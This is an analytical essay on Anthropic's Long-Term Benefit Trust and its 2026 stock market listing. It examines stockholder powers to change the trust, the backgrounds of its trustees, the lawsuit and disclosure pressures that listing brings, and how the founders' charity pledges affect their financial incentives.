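The trust's designers let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this power as a "failsafe." The trust was an experiment, and the trustees chose their own successors, so without the failsafe nobody could have corrected them if they had begun to do the job badly.

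The failsafe also worried critics, because stockholders might use it to remove trustees who cost them money. Before November 2025, one of two routes for changing the trust required 75% of the voting power, excluding some kinds of stock, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Outsiders could not check the full rules because the trust agreement was secret. In the charter that preceded the listing, loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust, and inferred that the power must be in the agreement.

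*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the agreement with its October filing. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The prospectus's cover page says that employees can vote Class E stock only on "certain limited matters", which fits his conclusion if those matters include changes to the trust. The cover page does not give the majority required.

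If Mowshowitz is right, Amazon and the public cannot remove the trustees to protect their investments, but the people who can remove them also have a lot of money at stake. If the three-month delay cut the share price by 10%, Anthropic's employees would lose about $23 billion of their roughly $235 billion in paper wealth, an average of more than $4 million each.

The size of the required majority therefore matters. Suppose each of 5,300 employees had one vote. If the rule required half to agree, the founders would need to persuade about 2,650 people. If it required 85%, about 800 employees could protect the trust by refusing. Even an 85% threshold might not be enough in a crisis, since more than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees signed the letter supporting Altman in 2023.

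Anthropic's staff might also side with the trustees. Many joined because they were worried about AI, and nearly a tenth had signed the July letter asking for tools to slow it down. But employees lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, so someone who left for a more careful competitor could no longer vote to defend the trust. The voters will also change as the workforce does, which is another way amoral drift could affect the company.

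This power could have an effect even if the founders and employees never used it, because trustees who expected to lose a vote might accept a shorter delay.

Stockholders could also go to court if the trustees broke the trust's rules, though this is much less threatening than a right to rewrite those rules. The original agreement gave this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post, raises the worry that this was a loophole, but reports advice that such terms are normal in Delaware.

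### Ben Bernanke and the other trustees

The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments. The other three, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, came from charities.

Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to lead AI safety at a government institute, according to the company's announcement as quoted in a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Both departures show how an overseer can lose expertise by taking a strict view of conflicts. Matheny and Christiano knew more about AI policy and safety than most of the people who could have replaced them.

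Three new trustees joined in 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had helped write a report for the state on regulating frontier AI, joined in January. Anthropic also cited his background in international affairs. Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, followed in July. The company expected him to help it anticipate AI's effects on jobs and economies. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

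All three are distinguished, but none made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, describes Bernanke as a heavyweight addition to a structure that critics still question.

One can reply that trustees mostly choose directors, which takes a different skill from judging a safety test. Bernanke has also seen what happens when banks and their supervisors misjudge a risk that seemed small for years. He may be better prepared than a machine learning researcher to ask what would happen if everyone involved were wrong.

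That reply would be stronger if the trust had chosen safety specialists as directors. According to loops, the trust's three appointees on the board in early October were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Narasimhan at least has relevant experience, having overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell anything, but Anthropic usually does not have to.

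Dario Amodei, who also sits on the board, is much better placed to judge a frontier model than any of these three, and he owns about $20 billion of shares. If he says that a test result is harmless, the others could ask METR or the company's own researchers for a second opinion, but only if they realized they needed one. The trust could reduce this problem by filling its vacancy with an alignment researcher or by hiring its own technical staff.

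### What the stock market listing changes

Corporate law scholars had doubts about structures like this before Anthropic listed. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, argued in the Harvard Business Review that companies with a social purpose cannot rely on ordinary corporate governance, but that it will be hard to restrain the profit motive even with inventive structures. In November 2026 he discussed Anthropic's filing with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

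Tallarita's doubt applies even if shareholders have no votes, because a listed company needs a healthy share price to pay its staff and raise more money. Anthropic has about $895 billion of spending commitments and must now report its results every quarter. Vonk observes that nobody knows how Anthropic will balance profit and purpose when growth is slower than expected.

Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue. In an unlisted Delaware public benefit corporation, they need 2% of the stock to sue directors over how they balance profit and purpose, which would be worth around $30 billion at Anthropic's offering price. In a listed one, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares. A hedge fund that thinks the directors are too cautious or an employee who thinks they are too reckless could own enough to sue.

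Few such lawsuits are likely to succeed, because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved. The main effect may be that Anthropic's directors keep careful records of why they delayed or released a model.

Shareholders can sue a listed company for misleading them more easily than a private one. If Anthropic told investors that its monitoring worked well and they later learned otherwise, a fall in the share price could cost the company billions in damages. The shareholders would be protecting their own money, but the threat of a lawsuit would give executives a reason to be honest about safety with everyone. It could also encourage them to promise less. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) argues that the company's filing gives it "wiggle room" on that promise.

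The founders did warn investors, in a letter included with the prospectus, that they might choose to move more slowly than they could if that made their systems safer, even if it put them at a competitive disadvantage. Their example was the model they initially held back because it was too good at hacking. An investor who bought shares after reading the letter would have trouble claiming to be surprised by a safety delay.

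Amodei said on the first day of trading that Anthropic had an "obsession with safety and public benefit" built in from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Critics told NPR that the listing would test this. Anthropic risked revenue for a principle in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it was private then and had no public share price to consider.

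### Fortunes promised to charity

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could answer part of the worry about money. Amodei mentioned the pledge in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, while discussing the danger that AI could concentrate wealth in very few hands. The pledge addresses that danger fairly directly but does less about biased judgement.

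Suppose a founder owns $20 billion of shares and a safety delay would cut their value by 5%, or $1 billion. If she keeps her pledge, she will lose $200 million and her chosen charities will lose $800 million. The more she cares about those charities, the more tempted she will be to object to the delay.

| Value she puts on a dollar for her charities | How large the loss feels to her |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million |
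| Half as much as a dollar of her own | $600 million |
| As much as a dollar of her own | $1 billion |

The pledge therefore weakens the financial incentive least for the most generous founder. She may also find it easier to justify a risk, because she can tell herself that a delay would mean her donations save fewer lives. Even a founder with no interest in charity would have $200 million to lose.

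Instead of relying on a revocable pledge, a founder who wanted to remove the bias could give her shares away now to charities that would sell them and invest the money outside AI. She would then have much less reason to care about Anthropic's share price, although she might still want the company to win.

Shareholders can sometimes give away shares and keep the votes. Rijo found two agreements in the October filing that irrevocably let Amodei vote shares belonging to charitable shareholders. Such agreements may help keep the founders in control as they donate their wealth, but they also mean a donation can reduce a founder's financial stake without reducing his power.

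In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic separately promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, plus another 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Vonk puts the fund's holding at 6.5% of all stock after the listing. The fund might give to nonprofits or directly pay people who lose work because of AI.

The fund gives Anthropic's directors a charitable reason to want growth. If the company were worth $100 at the baseline, the fund would hold $5. If the value rose to $150 and the board added the extra 2%, the fund would hold $10.50. A director who owned no shares could sincerely believe that a profitable release would do a great deal of good, much as the directors of the OpenAI Foundation could.

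### No public disagreement so far

There appears to be no public case of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. The obvious occasions came in one week of February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause and refused the Pentagon, but nothing public suggests that the trustees objected to either decision. They may have agreed with both, or changed details in private before the announcements.

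*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the trust had its majority, objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic has since published the agreement and given the trust its fourth seat, which weakens the legal side of that objection, but it still hasn't shown that the trust can act against stockholders' wishes in practice.

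Trustees can be useful without a public fight. A chief executive who knows that four directors might vote against a release may delay it before they ask. Outsiders would then see a careful company, but they would see much the same thing if management was careful anyway and the trustees approved whatever it proposed.

The trustees have a regular opportunity to disagree in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic's staff wrote the rest, in which the company assesses its own progress on making AI safe and sharing its benefits.
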